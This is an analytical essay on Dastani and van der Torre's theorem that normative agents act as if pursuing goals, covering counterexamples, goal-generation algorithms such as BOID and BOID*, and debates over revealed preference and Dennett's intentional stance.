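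Their proof of the converse is one line long and appeals to the *U*-closed property. That is enough only if a decision that meets another's goals leaves exactly the same rules unreached. The argument above showed only that it leaves no *additional* rules unreached. When δ* was optimal, its optimality ruled out δ leaving fewer, but nothing rules this out for an arbitrary *U*-closed set.

A small example refutes the general theorem. A caretaker ought always to keep the door locked, which gives the rule ⊤ ⇒ *p*. She has one belief, that turning the key locks the door, written *a* ⇒ *p*. There are no facts and no initial decision.

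1. If she does nothing, she has no expectations about the door, so the rule is unreached.
2. Take the set of all decisions that leave this rule unreached. It is *U*-closed by construction, and it contains only feasible decisions, since a contradictory decision leaves nothing unreached.
3. Read the goals off doing nothing. There is no positive goal because she does not expect *p*. There is no negative goal because ⊤ always holds. Both lists are empty.
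4. Every decision meets an empty list of goals, including the decision to turn the key.
5. Turning the key fulfils the rule, so it is not in the set, although by the theorem it should be.

So a caretaker who always leaves the door unlocked meets the goals derived from her decision, but we cannot infer from those goals that she would refuse to turn the key. The goal set includes the obligations that she fulfils or avoids but omits those she neglects.

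The converse does hold for a set that satisfies a stronger condition. Whenever the set contains a decision, it must also contain every feasible decision whose unreached rules are all among the first decision's unreached rules. The agent then never rejects a feasible decision that does at least as well on every rule as one it accepts. The set of optimal decisions satisfies this condition, but so do many other sets.

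The result also applies to an agent that settles for any decision that is good enough, without requiring it to be optimal. Such an agent is in the spirit of Herbert Simon's work on aspiration levels, which Dastani and van der Torre cite as a forerunner of goal-based planning. If the clinic ranks O1 above O2 and O2 above O3, the agent might accept any decision at least as good as uploading with notices. It would then accept uploading with notices, and it would accept not uploading whether or not it sent notices. Each acceptable decision meets a goal set derived from an acceptable decision, and no unacceptable feasible decision does. The set of all feasible decisions also satisfies this condition, which raises the question of whether the as-if claim rules out any behaviour.

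We could also repair the general theorem by adding goals. For every unreached rule *x* ⇒ *y*, we would add *x* to the positive goals and *y* to the negative ones. A decision that meets the enlarged goal set leaves exactly the same rules unreached as the original decision, so the one-line proof becomes correct. For the caretaker, *p* is now a negative goal, which turning the key would violate.

But this repair gives agents goals that they should not have. The clinic's agent that uploads the records would acquire the negative goal "not shared", as if it were trying to make sure that the records did not stay private, when it shares them only because it expects no diagnosis otherwise. The original definition avoids this mistake by leaving unreached obligations out of the goals, but the theorem then fails for some agents.

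The definition of *U*-closed also has a smaller error, again to do with feasibility. It requires the set to contain *every* decision with the same unreached rules, including contradictory decisions, which leave no rules unreached. So if an agent has a feasible decision that leaves no rules unreached, its set of optimal decisions is not *U*-closed, and the theorem as printed does not cover it. Restricting the definition to feasible decisions fixes this.

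### Joint goals

The companion paper is mainly about groups. Each agent has its own decision variables, beliefs and ranked desires, but no ranking compares one agent's desires with another's. A decision profile lists one decision for each agent. To find what the group expects from a profile, we work out each agent's expectations from its own decision and combine them. We then read off the positive and negative joint goals from all the agents' desire rules, as before.

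In one of the paper's examples, two agents both desire that *p* and *q* hold together. One can bring about *p* without ruling out *q*, and the other can bring about *q* without ruling out *p*. Neither can ensure both on its own, but if each does its part, the joint goal is "*p* and *q*".

A profile is a Pareto decision if no feasible profile is better for every agent. With a single agent, a Pareto decision is the same as an optimal decision, and the proof carries over to groups with little change. Suppose *P* is a Pareto decision and a feasible profile *Q* meets the joint goals derived from *P*. By the earlier argument, applied to each agent's rules in turn, no agent has any unreached desires in *Q* that it did not have in *P*. So *Q* is at least as good as *P* for every agent. If some feasible profile *R* were better than *Q* for every agent, it would also be better than *P* for every agent,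 which is impossible because *P* is a Pareto decision. So *Q* is a Pareto decision. The same argument works under the stricter standard that no feasible profile may be better for one agent and at least as good for the rest.

Feasibility must be defined even more carefully for a group. Suppose one agent wants a window open and expects pulling a lever to open it, while another wants it closed and expects pressing a button to close it. Each decision is feasible alone, but together they produce a contradiction. Dastani and van der Torre use an example of this form to explain why one agent's feasible decisions may depend on another's. However, when they turn the agents' rules into a game, they allow every profile of individually feasible decisions, including pulling the lever and pressing the button. A contradiction implies everything, so both agents would get what they want, and the best outcome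 would be a window that is both open and closed. The proof for Pareto decisions therefore requires profiles that are feasible as a whole.

Even where the proof works, a joint goal need not be one that the agents share. Suppose one agent controls whether *p* holds and wants both *p* and *q*, with *p* more important. The other controls whether *q* holds and wants neither, with the absence of *p* more important. The agent that controls *p* does better by bringing it about, whatever the other does, and the agent that controls *q* does better by preventing it. (The companion paper uses this example to illustrate that a group may have no dominant decision, one in which each agent's choice is best for it whatever the others do. By the paper's own definition, this profile is dominant.)

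The resulting profile is a Pareto decision, and its joint goals are "*p*" and "not *q*". These goals combine the two agents' successes. Each agent has a desire for one of them and a desire against the other, so neither would accept the pair as a description of what it wants.

### Where the group version fails

Dastani and van der Torre also claim that groups that end up in a Nash equilibrium act as if they maximise joint goals. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own decision. A group can be stuck in an equilibrium that is bad for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The version of this game in the paper is a counterexample to the claim.

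The two prisoners, Ann and Bob, can each cooperate or defect. Ann has three unconditional desires: that Bob cooperates while she defects, that Bob cooperates, and that she avoids cooperating while Bob defects. Bob has the same three desires with the roles exchanged. They have no beliefs beyond their own choices, so we can count the unreached desires directly.

| Profile | Ann's unreached desires | Bob's unreached desires | Number of joint goals |
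|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann defects, Bob cooperates | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ann cooperates, Bob defects | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For each prisoner, every desire that is unreached in a better row is also unreached in a worse row, so the ranking of the desires makes no difference. Ann does better by defecting whether Bob cooperates (0 unreached desires instead of 1) or defects (2 instead of 3). The same holds for Bob, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

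The joint goals derived from mutual defection are that Ann does not cooperate while Bob defects, and that Bob does not cooperate while Ann defects. There are no negative goals, because all the desires are unconditional. Mutual cooperation meets both goals, so by the general theorem it should be a Nash equilibrium. But it is not, because either prisoner would gain by defecting.

The set of equilibria in this game is *U*-closed and contains only feasible profiles, so the earlier repairs concerning feasibility don't help. A generous reading of "maximise" doesn't save the claim either. Mutual cooperation achieves both goals that mutual defection achieves and two more, that Ann cooperates and that Bob cooperates, so it leaves each prisoner with one fewer unmet desire. A group trying to maximise its joint goals would therefore cooperate.

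The full theorem fails for Nash equilibria because each agent in an equilibrium compares its decision only with what it could do alone. A profile that meets the same joint goals may differ from the equilibrium in several agents' decisions at once. No single agent could have reached such a profile, and an agent may want to leave it. Only the easy half of the theorem holds for equilibria, namely that an equilibrium meets the goals derived from it.

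### Two descriptions of the same decision

The corrected theorem for optimal decisions is sound, but it serves a different purpose from Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences among acts. An agent's preferences can violate Savage's axioms. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no utility function represents her preferences, and an observer could discover this from her choices.

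Dastani and van der Torre start from the agent's rules and impose no axioms on its behaviour. They use the rules to define which decisions are optimal, and then use the rules and those decisions to define the goals. The theorem shows that the same decisions can be described by the rules they leave unreached or by the goals they meet. The second description can be useful, just as it can help to describe a point on a map by its distance and direction instead of its coordinates. But an observer who has seen only the agent's choices cannot use the theorem to discover its goals, because she would need to know its rules first.

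She may not be able to infer the rules from the choices, because different rules can lead to the same choices. Suppose three agents have the clinic agent's beliefs.

- The original agent has O1, O2 and O3, with diagnosis ranked above privacy.
- A second agent has only the rules ⊤ ⇒ *diagnosis* and ⊤ ⇒ *notified*, and no obligation to keep anything private.
- A third has only the rules ⊤ ⇒ *u* and ⊤ ⇒ *i*, which oblige it to upload the records and send the notices whatever the results.

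All three agents have the same optimal decisions, namely those that commit them to uploading the records and sending notices. The agent with a privacy obligation and the agent without one also have the same goals, "notified" and "diagnosis", while the agent with rules about its own actions has the goals "upload" and "send notices". So an observer who knows every optimal decision in this situation can't work out the agent's rules or goals. Even an observer who also knows the goals can't tell whether the agent has an obligation to protect privacy.

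The difference matters when the facts change. If a diagnosis arrives from the family doctor, the agent with a privacy obligation stops uploading, while the agent obliged to upload keeps uploading. The agent obliged only to get a diagnosis and keep patients informed has no reason to prefer either option. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, by contrast, leaves only the unit and zero point of the utilities undetermined.

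In closing, Dastani and van der Torre wrote that their results suggest that "any group decision can be understood as reaching for goals". This claim is weaker than the one in their abstract, which says that a group acts as if it is maximising the joint goals it achieves. The prisoners who both defect can be understood as reaching for the two goals they meet, but they are not maximising their joint goals.

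## The view that the result justifies building agents around goals

Describing an agent's optimal decisions in terms of goals is useful to a programmer if that description is easier to compute with. Dastani and van der Torre proposed that a program could first generate goals and then plan to reach them, and they took their theorem as a reason to expect the program to make the same decisions as an agent that decides optimally.

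### Two algorithms

The direct method follows the definitions:

1. List every decision.
2. Work out the expected consequences of each one.
3. Rank the decisions by their unreached obligations.

The first difficulty is the number of decisions the program must list. An agent with 20 yes-or-no decision variables has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 ways to settle all of them, and $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, decisions if we include those that leave variables open. The program cannot simply ignore these partial decisions, because one of them may be the best. Suppose a hiker ought to carry a rope if she takes the ridge path and a map if she does not, and she has neither. Either choice leaves an obligation unreached, but leaving the matter open triggers neither obligation, so indecision is best by the theory's standard. A designer who finds this evasive can require every decision to settle every variable,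 which brings the count back to about a million.

The goal-based method replaces the long list of decisions with a list of goal sets:

1. Generate the possible sets of goals.
2. Discard those that no feasible decision can meet.
3. For each remaining set, find the decisions that meet it.
4. Rank these decisions.

The new list is shorter when an agent has many possible actions and few obligations. An agent can try to fulfil an obligation, avoid its condition or neglect it, so *n* obligations produce at most $3^n$ goal sets. Five obligations produce at most 243, but 13 can produce 1,594,323, which is more than the 1,048,576 ways to settle 20 yes-or-no variables. The clinic's agent has only two decision variables, whether to upload the records and whether to send notices, so it has four full decisions. It has three obligations, but the obligations to keep records private (O1) and to get a diagnosis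 (O3) always apply, so it can only try to fulfil or neglect them. Listing the four decisions is quicker than listing the 12 combinations this allows.

The theorem can also shorten planning. Once the program has the goals of an optimal decision, it can stop at the first feasible plan that meets them. The printed algorithm does not use this shortcut, because it collects the decisions for every feasible goal set and ranks them at the end.

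A designer can find the right goals with less computation by having a program go through the obligations in order of priority. For each one, the program checks whether some feasible decision would fulfil or avoid it and every obligation accepted so far. If so, it accepts the obligation, and otherwise it drops it. Since an obligation outweighs all those below it, the agent never gains by giving up an accepted obligation for lower ones, so the result is optimal.

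Suppose the clinic ranks diagnosis (O3) first, privacy (O1) second and notifying patients of any sharing (O2) third. The program accepts O3 because the agent can get a diagnosis by uploading the records. It then drops O1 because the agent cannot also keep the records private, and accepts O2 because the agent can still send notices. With 20 obligations, the program would make 20 such checks.

Each check may still take a long time. Suppose the agent has a single obligation, ⊤ ⇒ *p*, and a single belief rule with the conclusion *p* and a long formula about the decision variables as its condition. To reach the goal *p*, the program has to find settings of the variables that make the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. So goals do not make hard decision problems easy in general. Dastani and van der Torre acknowledged that computing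 the goals remains computationally hard, and suggested using rules of thumb or restricting the logic. They did not measure how much time the goal-based method saves, so the claim that it saves time has to be justified separately for each application.

### Simon and Newell

Dastani and van der Torre credit Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, with the division between generating goals and planning how to achieve them. Simon held that people seldom have the time or information to find the best option. Instead, they set an aspiration level, a standard for what is good enough, and take the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house might decide on a price and accept the first offer that reaches it, without estimating what later offers might be.

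A goal determines when a planning program can stop searching. Stopping early normally risks missing a better option, but under the theorem there is no such risk if the goals come from an optimal decision.

In a 1982 paper, Newell introduced the knowledge level, a way of describing a system that leaves out its code and data structures. At this level, we describe the agent's knowledge and goals, and predict that it will take an action it knows will lead to one of its goals. For example, we describe a chess program as knowing the rules and the position and having winning as its goal. This description is the same whether the program stores the board as a grid or as a list of pieces.

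Designers can use a description of what an agent should know and pursue as a specification, and then write any program that behaves accordingly. This fits the as-if claim well, but it supports goal-based programs less directly than it may seem. If goals are part of the specification, a program could meet it by storing goals or by comparing unreached obligations.

### A shortcut for generating goals

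A goal-based program needs a cheap way to generate goals. The companion paper suggests applying the belief rules and the motivational rules together, starting from the facts and whatever the agent has already decided. With obligation rules, the positive goals then come from

$$G^+ \subseteq E_{B \cup O}(F \cup \delta^0)$$

where $E_{B \cup O}$ is the extension under both kinds of rule. Suppose an employee learns that her train is not running. She believes that she will be late if it is not running, and she ought to phone her manager if she will be late. By applying one rule after the other, she arrives at the goal of phoning, and she has not had to compare any decisions.

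The method is incomplete when actions have effects. The clinic's agent starts with no facts and no decisions. O1 and O3 apply in every situation, so the first round yields "not shared" and "diagnosis". None of the belief rules applies, because each depends on a choice about uploading or sending notices that the agent has not yet made. O2 does not apply either, because nothing implies that the records have been shared. The process stops there and never produces the goal "notified".

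If the clinic ranks diagnosis above privacy, the agent will now plan for a diagnosis, and uploading the records is enough to get one. If its planner stops at the first plan it finds, the agent will upload them without telling the patients. The final ranking would select a plan that also notifies the patients if the planner returned every plan, but the program would then lose much of the saving.

Running the shortcut again after each choice helps only partly. Once uploading is among the agent's decisions, the rules produce "shared" and then "notified", and the agent can still send notices. But suppose the notice system is out of order and the clinic ranks O2 highest. The agent should then keep the records where they are, since sharing them would trigger an obligation that it can't meet. If it discovers the goal "notified" only after uploading, it is too late to avoid that obligation.

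Dastani and van der Torre state that the shortcut is complete when the belief rules do not describe the effects of actions. Such an agent can believe that rain makes the road slippery but not that braking slows the car. The shortcut therefore works best for agents that have little to plan. They can fulfil obligations about their own conduct, such as sending notices, but have no beliefs about how their actions would change the world.

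Even this restricted claim needs a qualification, because the theory allows an obligation's conclusion to combine the agent's conduct with the state of the world. Suppose an agent ought to ensure that either it has deleted a file or the storage company has encrypted the file. If the agent deletes the file, it ought to log the deletion. The agent doesn't know whether the company has encrypted the file and can't influence whether it does, so it can be sure of meeting the first obligation only by deleting the file. Every optimal decision therefore includes deleting the file and logging the deletion. The shortcut yields the goal "deleted or encrypted", but never the goal "logged", because "deleted or encrypted" does not imply that the agent deletes the file.

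If each conclusion is only about conduct or only about the world, the shortcut finds the positive goals of at least one optimal decision. Any optimal decision can be reduced to what the agent had already decided and the choices that follow from the facts through the obligations the decision meets. This smaller decision leaves no additional obligation unreached, so it is also optimal. The shortcut generates all of its positive goals, but its negative goals have to be found another way.

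### How BOID settles conflicts

The BOID architecture, which has separate components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, also generates goals by applying rules forward. Broersen and colleagues designed it for an agent that faces more demands than it can meet. They distinguished fifteen kinds of conflict, one for each combination of components involved. Two obligations may conflict, as when an honest answer would be impolite. A belief may conflict with a desire, as when someone wants a long vacation but knows she can't get time off. All four components are involved when a traveller intends to go to a conference, ought to save money by choosing either a cheap flight or a cheap hotel, wants the better hotel, and learns that a secretary has already booked the expensive flight.

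In the simplest version of BOID, every rule has its own number, and the program tries lower-numbered rules first. It starts with the agent's observations and applies the belief rules until they add nothing new. It then applies one rule from the next component and returns to the belief rules to work out the consequences. A rule cannot apply if its conclusion contradicts something the program has already accepted, so when two rules conflict, only the one applied first takes effect. When no rule adds anything, the program passes the result to a planner.

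The order of the components defines the type of agent. Six of the 24 possible orders put beliefs first. Broersen and colleagues call these agents realistic, since letting any other component override beliefs leads to wishful thinking or to plans the agent cannot carry out. A stable agent puts intentions directly after beliefs. If it intends to go to the cinema and then learns that it ought to visit its mother, it goes to the cinema unless something makes it reconsider. An open-minded agent puts intentions last and visits its mother if its obligations or desires favour the visit.

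These priorities do not always lead to the decision that is optimal under the 2002 theory. Under that theory, the pharmacy's agent refuses a delivery of vaccine because its refrigerator is broken and the obligation to keep accepted vaccine cold outranks the obligation to accept deliveries. In the simplest version of BOID, the agent accepts the delivery, because nothing blocks the obligation to accept and the obligation to keep the vaccine cold does not apply until the agent has accepted it. The agent's belief about the refrigerator then blocks the more important obligation, and the agent is left with warm vaccine. The decisions differ because BOID's priorities settle conflicts only between rules that already apply, while the theory's priorities also cover obligations that a decision would trigger.

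Broersen and colleagues recognised the general problem and illustrated it with an example from Dignum and colleagues. Al has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris and cannot do both. He also ought to tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's task. If the task is trivial but failing to tell Bob would badly damage Al's reputation, the duty to tell should affect which promise he keeps. But that duty arises only once he has decided not to do Bob's task.

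A program that considers only the smallest set of conflicting rules will compare the two promises and miss the duty. The full version of BOID therefore builds several complete extensions, each containing all the consequences of its rules, and another component selects one. This comes close to comparing whole decisions, a step that goals were supposed to make unnecessary.

The clinic's agent cannot reason forward from "diagnosis" to "upload". A designer might add the belief rule *diagnosis* ⇒ *u*, because there will be a diagnosis only if the agent uploads the records. BOID then works well. If O3 comes first, the program moves from "diagnosis" to "upload" and then to "shared", which blocks the goal of keeping the records private and triggers O2, producing "notified". But the added rule goes from a result to the means of achieving it, and an agent that treats such rules as ordinary beliefs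 will make serious mistakes.

### Reasoning from purposes

*BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) illustrates the danger with an example from Richmond Thomason. An agent wants decaffeinated coffee and believes it can have some only if some is available. If the designer writes this belief as the rule "if I have decaf, decaf is available", the agent can turn its desire for decaf into a goal and then conclude, without evidence, that decaf is available.

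Their revised architecture, BOID\*, has two kinds of rule. Forward rules run from what the agent observes to what it expects or does. Backward rules run from a purpose to what the agent would need to achieve it. All obligations and desires become backward rules. In the coffee example, the agent reasons from wanting decaf to needing it to be available, and forms the intention to have decaf if it is available. It acts on this intention only if it can conclude from its forward rules that decaf is available.

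Suppose an agent wants dinner. It works backwards from dinner to buying pasta, and from buying pasta to going to the supermarket. It then forms intentions in the reverse order: go to the supermarket, buy pasta when there, and have dinner after buying it. The agent never adopts a chain that depends on something it firmly believes to be false, and it prefers chains with higher priority.

The designer can assign priorities to purposes instead of particular actions. In an example that Pandžić and colleagues adapted from John Horty, an agent on its way to meet a friend for lunch comes across a drowning child. In the original BOID, the designer would rank the rule about helping above the rule about keeping the appointment. In BOID\*, the agent would help in order to save a life and go to lunch in order to keep a promise, and it ranks saving a life higher. A designer who ranks a few purposes does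 not have to anticipate every pair of actions that might conflict.

BOID\* also revises old intentions. The agent discards an intention if a necessary condition for it turns out to be impossible, and lowers its priority if a more important purpose rules it out. The printed definitions contain a slip, because they set the priority number of an overridden intention to 0, while the procedure that generates goals applies the lowest-numbered rule first. If the other numbers are positive, the overridden intention to go to lunch would come first and block the intention to help the child. Reversing one of the two conventions fixes this.

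Pandžić and colleagues support their design with worked examples, which show that the backward rules avoid particular errors but not that the agent's intentions always match an optimal decision. Showing that would require a theorem relating BOID\* to some standard for decisions, like the one Dastani and van der Torre tried to provide for their own goals.

### Goals with deadlines and duration

The 2002 theory leaves out time, but anyone who programs a working agent has to decide when a goal begins and ends. Programmers commonly distinguish achievement goals, such as getting a diagnosis, which end when the agent reaches them, from maintenance goals, such as keeping records private, which the agent has to keep meeting. In the theory, "diagnosis" and "not shared" are both positive goals, and the goal set doesn't specify which kind each one is. A planner that treated "not shared" as an achievement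 goal could mark it as achieved and later share the records.

*Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) proposed a single general definition of a goal to unify the various types. It also described an abstract architecture in which an agent adopts, pursues and drops goals, and used it to characterise the types already in use. This work describes what happens after goal generation, and a designer who starts from the theorem would need something like it before she could run her program.

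N-2APL, a programming language for agents published in 2012, adds deadlines and sanctions. An obligation requires an agent to bring about some state by a given time, and a prohibition forbids a state. An agent can violate either and accept the sanction if compliance would prevent it from achieving a more important goal. Its designers proved that N-2APL agents commit to plans that achieve their most important goals and obligations by the deadlines while respecting their most important prohibitions. This result is closer to what a designer needs than the 2002 theorem, because it concerns the plans a program will commit to. But it assumes that the agent already has its goals and norms, with priorities and deadlines, so it does not solve the problem of generating goals from conditional obligations.

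Pardo and Strasser address that problem with offline goal reasoning, in which the agent works out its goals before it acts. Revising goals during a plan may be enough for a delivery robot that finds a corridor blocked, but not for the clinic's agent if it cannot send notices and discovers its duty to notify patients only after uploading their records.

Pardo and Strasser's design can use different normative systems or deontic logics to generate the goals, so a designer is not tied to one theory of obligation. Their main results include a characterisation and comparison of completeness classes. This bears directly on the shortcut's weakness, because a designer who relies on generated goals has to know for which problems the generator misses nothing.

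Building an agent around goals also lets programmers change how it pursues a goal without changing the goal itself. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* describes an approach that lets programmers give an agent new goals while it is running. The agent can pursue them with a mixture of plans written by people and policies learned from rewards, through reinforcement learning. A clinic could then replace a hand-coded procedure for sending notices with a learned one and keep the goal "notified". This is a good practical reason to build agents around goals, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

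### Equivalence and cost

A sceptic can accept the theorem and still object that goals need not be the right internal structure for an agent, since many different programs produce the same optimal decisions. One could look up each decision in a table prepared in advance, and another could add up numerical weights for the unreached obligations. The procedure that goes down the priority order can also do without stored goals by keeping a list of accepted obligations. The theorem holds for all of these programs, so it gives no reason to prefer the one with goals.

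The designer can reply that she only needs a program that makes the same decisions as the direct method with less computation, whether or not goals are the right structure. Programmers accept similar substitutions all the time without asking which version is the true one. For example, a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a machine, may replace a slow calculation with a faster one that gives the same result.

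This is a good reply, but the designer then has to establish the equivalence for the program she actually writes. Wellman and Doyle worked on a similar problem in 1991. They defined goals in terms of an agent's preferences, which gave designers a criterion for checking goal-based planning strategies. Only some of the common operations that planners perform on goals met this criterion. So a planner can start with the right goals and still make bad decisions by performing invalid operations on them.

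The equivalence in the 2002 theorem holds only for goals derived from an optimal decision, under fixed facts and rules. It does not hold when the goal generator is incomplete. If the clinic's agent never generates the goal "notified", it can carry out its other goals perfectly and still do worse than an agent that compares all its decisions. It needs less computation than that agent because it solves a different problem.

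The equivalence no longer holds once the norms change. Suppose the agent has stored the goals "diagnosis" and "notified", and the clinic then abolishes the obligation to get a diagnosis. By the theory's standard, the agent should now keep the records private, which meets every remaining obligation. But its list of goals does not include privacy, and the list does not record that "diagnosis" came from the abolished obligation. If the agent keeps working from the list, it will upload the records.

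Such changes are routine for an agent that works in an organisation. *Normative KGP Agents*, by Sadri, Stathis and Toni, extends an existing logical model of agents so that an agent's obligations and prohibitions depend on its roles, and both the roles and the norms can change during its lifetime. An agent like this has to trace its goals to their sources or generate them again whenever its role changes.

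A stored goal can remain after the reason for it is gone, even when the norms stay the same. For example, the patient's family doctor might send a diagnosis. The agent should then keep the records private, but a planner that accepts any plan meeting the stored goals "diagnosis" and "notified" may still upload the records and send notices. If the program instead drops "diagnosis" because the agent already has one, "notified" remains, and the agent may send patients notices about an upload that never took place.

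Researchers have paid more attention to what an agent can do with a goal than to when it should do it. *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents* credits earlier work with identifying the main stages of a goal's life, including operations to adopt, suspend, resume, drop and abort it. It found less work on connecting these operations to the deliberation that should trigger them. In that deliberation, the clinic's agent would have to recognise that the diagnosis from the family doctor removed the reason for uploading, and that without an upload it no longer had a reason to send notices.

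The simplest safeguard is to generate all the goals again after every change in the facts or the norms. In a busy clinic, this could cancel out whatever the program saved by planning for goals. Alternatively, the program could store the reasons along with the goals. The chains in BOID\* run from each purpose to the intentions that serve it, so a program could use them to find the intentions that a change affects and reconsider only those. It would also have to look for obligations that the change has made achievable, such as privacy after the family doctor's diagnosis, since these may not appear in any stored chain.

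## The dispute over whether as-if goals summarise conduct or are states inside the agent

A program that generates goals, stores them and plans to reach them has goals in a plain sense, since a programmer could print the list. An agent that compares its decisions by their unreached obligations stores no such list, yet it can make the same choices. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether this second agent has goals. Some hold that attributing goals to it only summarises its choices. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that it has a goal if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing the goal to it. Others hold that a goal is a state inside an agent that causes its choices, so an agent can behave as if it had a goal without having it.

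Most of the dispute is about preferences, beliefs and utilities, which decision theorists usually attribute to people, but the arguments also apply to goals.

### Goals as a summary of choices

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of as-if claims in a 1953 essay. He wrote that we could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that the player estimates the angles by eye, quickly calculates the balls' paths from formulas, and then makes the balls follow those paths. Friedman did not believe that players have to do any of this. In the passage that Evonomics quotes, he trusted the hypothesis because players who could not somehow reach "essentially the same result" would not be experts.

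This defence relies on a process that eliminates failures. Players who keep missing do not become experts. Friedman also argued that firms behave as if they were maximising profits, since firms that fall far short of doing so tend to go out of business. No such process supports the claim about BO rational agents, whose decisions are optimal by definition. Anyone who makes the claim about an actual program or person has to show separately that the decisions are optimal or close to optimal.

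An as-if model may also fail outside the conditions it was made for. If a billiard table were tilted by two degrees, a player who calculated each shot could add the slope to the formulas, while one who relied on practice would have to relearn the table. The decision theorist Peter Wakker calls a model paramorphic if it describes only the behaviour correctly, and homeomorphic if it also describes the underlying process correctly. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, quote his view that Friedman's argument for paramorphic models is legitimate when one wants to predict only a limited range of behaviour fixed in advance.

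Revealed preference theory, which began with the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938, treats preferences as patterns in what people choose. Saying that a shopper prefers tea to coffee means that she takes tea when she could have either. In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version they called "mindless economics". On their view, choices are the only evidence for an economic theory, and two theories that predict all the same choices are the same theory. This view is attractive because it lets economists study choice without settling any questions about the mind.

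On this view, saying that the clinic's agent has the goals "notified" and "diagnosis" is only shorthand for saying that its optimal decisions commit it to sending notices and uploading records. A second agent that follows different rules but makes the same choices has the same goals. If the two agents choose differently when the facts change, the economist can add those choices to the pattern without inspecting either program.

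Many critics reply that we can't infer an agent's preferences from its choices until we know what it believes. Suppose a nurse drinks vinegar from a bottle that she thinks contains water. We wouldn't conclude that she prefers vinegar. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) conceded that we need some mental states to describe the options an agent is choosing between. The nurse's option was to drink what she took to be water. But once we have described the options in this way, we can still treat her preferences among them as patterns in her choices.

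The BO rational agent fits this position well. Its belief rules determine what it expects from each decision, so we need them to describe its options. One option is to upload the records, expecting that outsiders will have them and that a diagnosis will follow. We can then use the agent's goals to summarise which options it takes.

Thoma went further in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, arguing that the behavioural reading is better even for explaining choices in everyday terms. If preferences are mental causes, something like a comparison of the options has to precede each choice. People who reach for their usual cereal make no such comparison, and Thoma argued that many deliberate and reasonable choices don't fit the model either. She would rather read preferences as patterns in behaviour and infer more basic attitudes, such as desires, from them. Her view allows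 for inner states but does not identify them with the decision theorist's preferences. On this view, the goals of the clinic's agent would be the pattern, and its obligation rules would be the more basic attitudes.

Another objection is that explanations that use revealed preferences are circular. If "she prefers tea" only means that she chooses tea, it cannot explain why she chose tea. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replied that one can explain choices by unifying them, without naming their causes. A single preference for tea over coffee can account for what a shopper buys on Monday, orders on Friday and packs for a journey.

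This reply helps less with the goals in Dastani and van der Torre's theorem. A revealed preference summarises many choices in different situations, but the theorem derives a goal set from one decision under fixed facts. If we attribute the goal "notified" to the agent only because it sent notices, using that goal to explain why it sent them does not connect the decision to any others. The obligation to notify patients whenever the agent shares their records does unify many decisions, but it is one of the rules we started with.

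Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argued that the right reading depends on the purpose. Okasha favoured the mental reading, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real, for describing how people decide. But we need the behavioural reading, on which they only represent preferences, to work out how people ought to decide. The mental reading makes advice difficult because, if utility measures how strongly someone wants an outcome, we need an argument for maximising its average instead of, say, giving extra weight to the worst case. On the behavioural reading, we only have to argue that the person's preferences should satisfy the axioms, and the utilities then follow from the theorem.

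Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, objected that the theorem adds nothing if we only advise someone to act as if she maximised expected utility. That advice just tells her to satisfy the axioms, which we had already assumed she should do. It also permits choices that don't maximise her actual expected utility. In their example, drinking a glass of old whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he pours it down the sink. He has still followed the advice as long as his preferences match those of some possible maximiser, such as a puritanical one.

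Telling a BO rational agent to act as if it maximised its normative goals adds nothing to telling it to make optimal decisions, and gives it no further reason to make them.

### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Dennett agreed that we can find out an agent's goals without looking inside it, but he did not think this makes goals a mere manner of speaking. We can predict what something will do by treating it as rational. We work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expect it to do whatever would get it what it wants. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In his essay "True Believers", included in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict this way really has beliefs and desires.

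Dennett imagined a Martian who predicts everything by physics, particle by particle, to show what we would miss without the intentional stance. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian needs an enormous calculation to reach the same prediction, and would have to start again if the husband took another road. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett as writing that patterns in human affairs impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor".

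Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed that a pattern is real if describing it shortens the message needed to reproduce the data. Suppose a picture of 900 dots forms alternating black and white squares, and we reverse some of the dots at random. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. We can instead describe the squares and list the exceptions, which by the standard formula of information theory take about 73 bits if we reversed 1 per cent of the dots, 422 at 10 per cent and 730 at 25 per cent. The squares are still a real pattern at 25 per cent because describing them shortens the message, but at 50 per cent the exceptions take the full 900 bits, so describing the squares saves nothing.

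Dennett thinks beliefs and goals are real in the same way as the squares. They need not fit everything an agent does, and they can exist before anyone notices them.

The clinic's agent passes this test easily. Over a year it might handle thousands of patients, some of whom already have a diagnosis from their family doctor. An observer could summarise the long record of its decisions by saying briefly that its main goal is a diagnosis, and that it also aims to keep records private and to ensure patients know if it shares them.

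On Dennett's view, an observer who has seen the agent keep records private whenever it had no need to share them would attribute a wish for privacy to it, even on days when it acts against that wish. The goals in the theorem are slightly different, because they leave out privacy when the agent uploads the records. Dennett's view therefore supports saying that the agent has goals, but it favours a description closer to the agent's ranked obligations.

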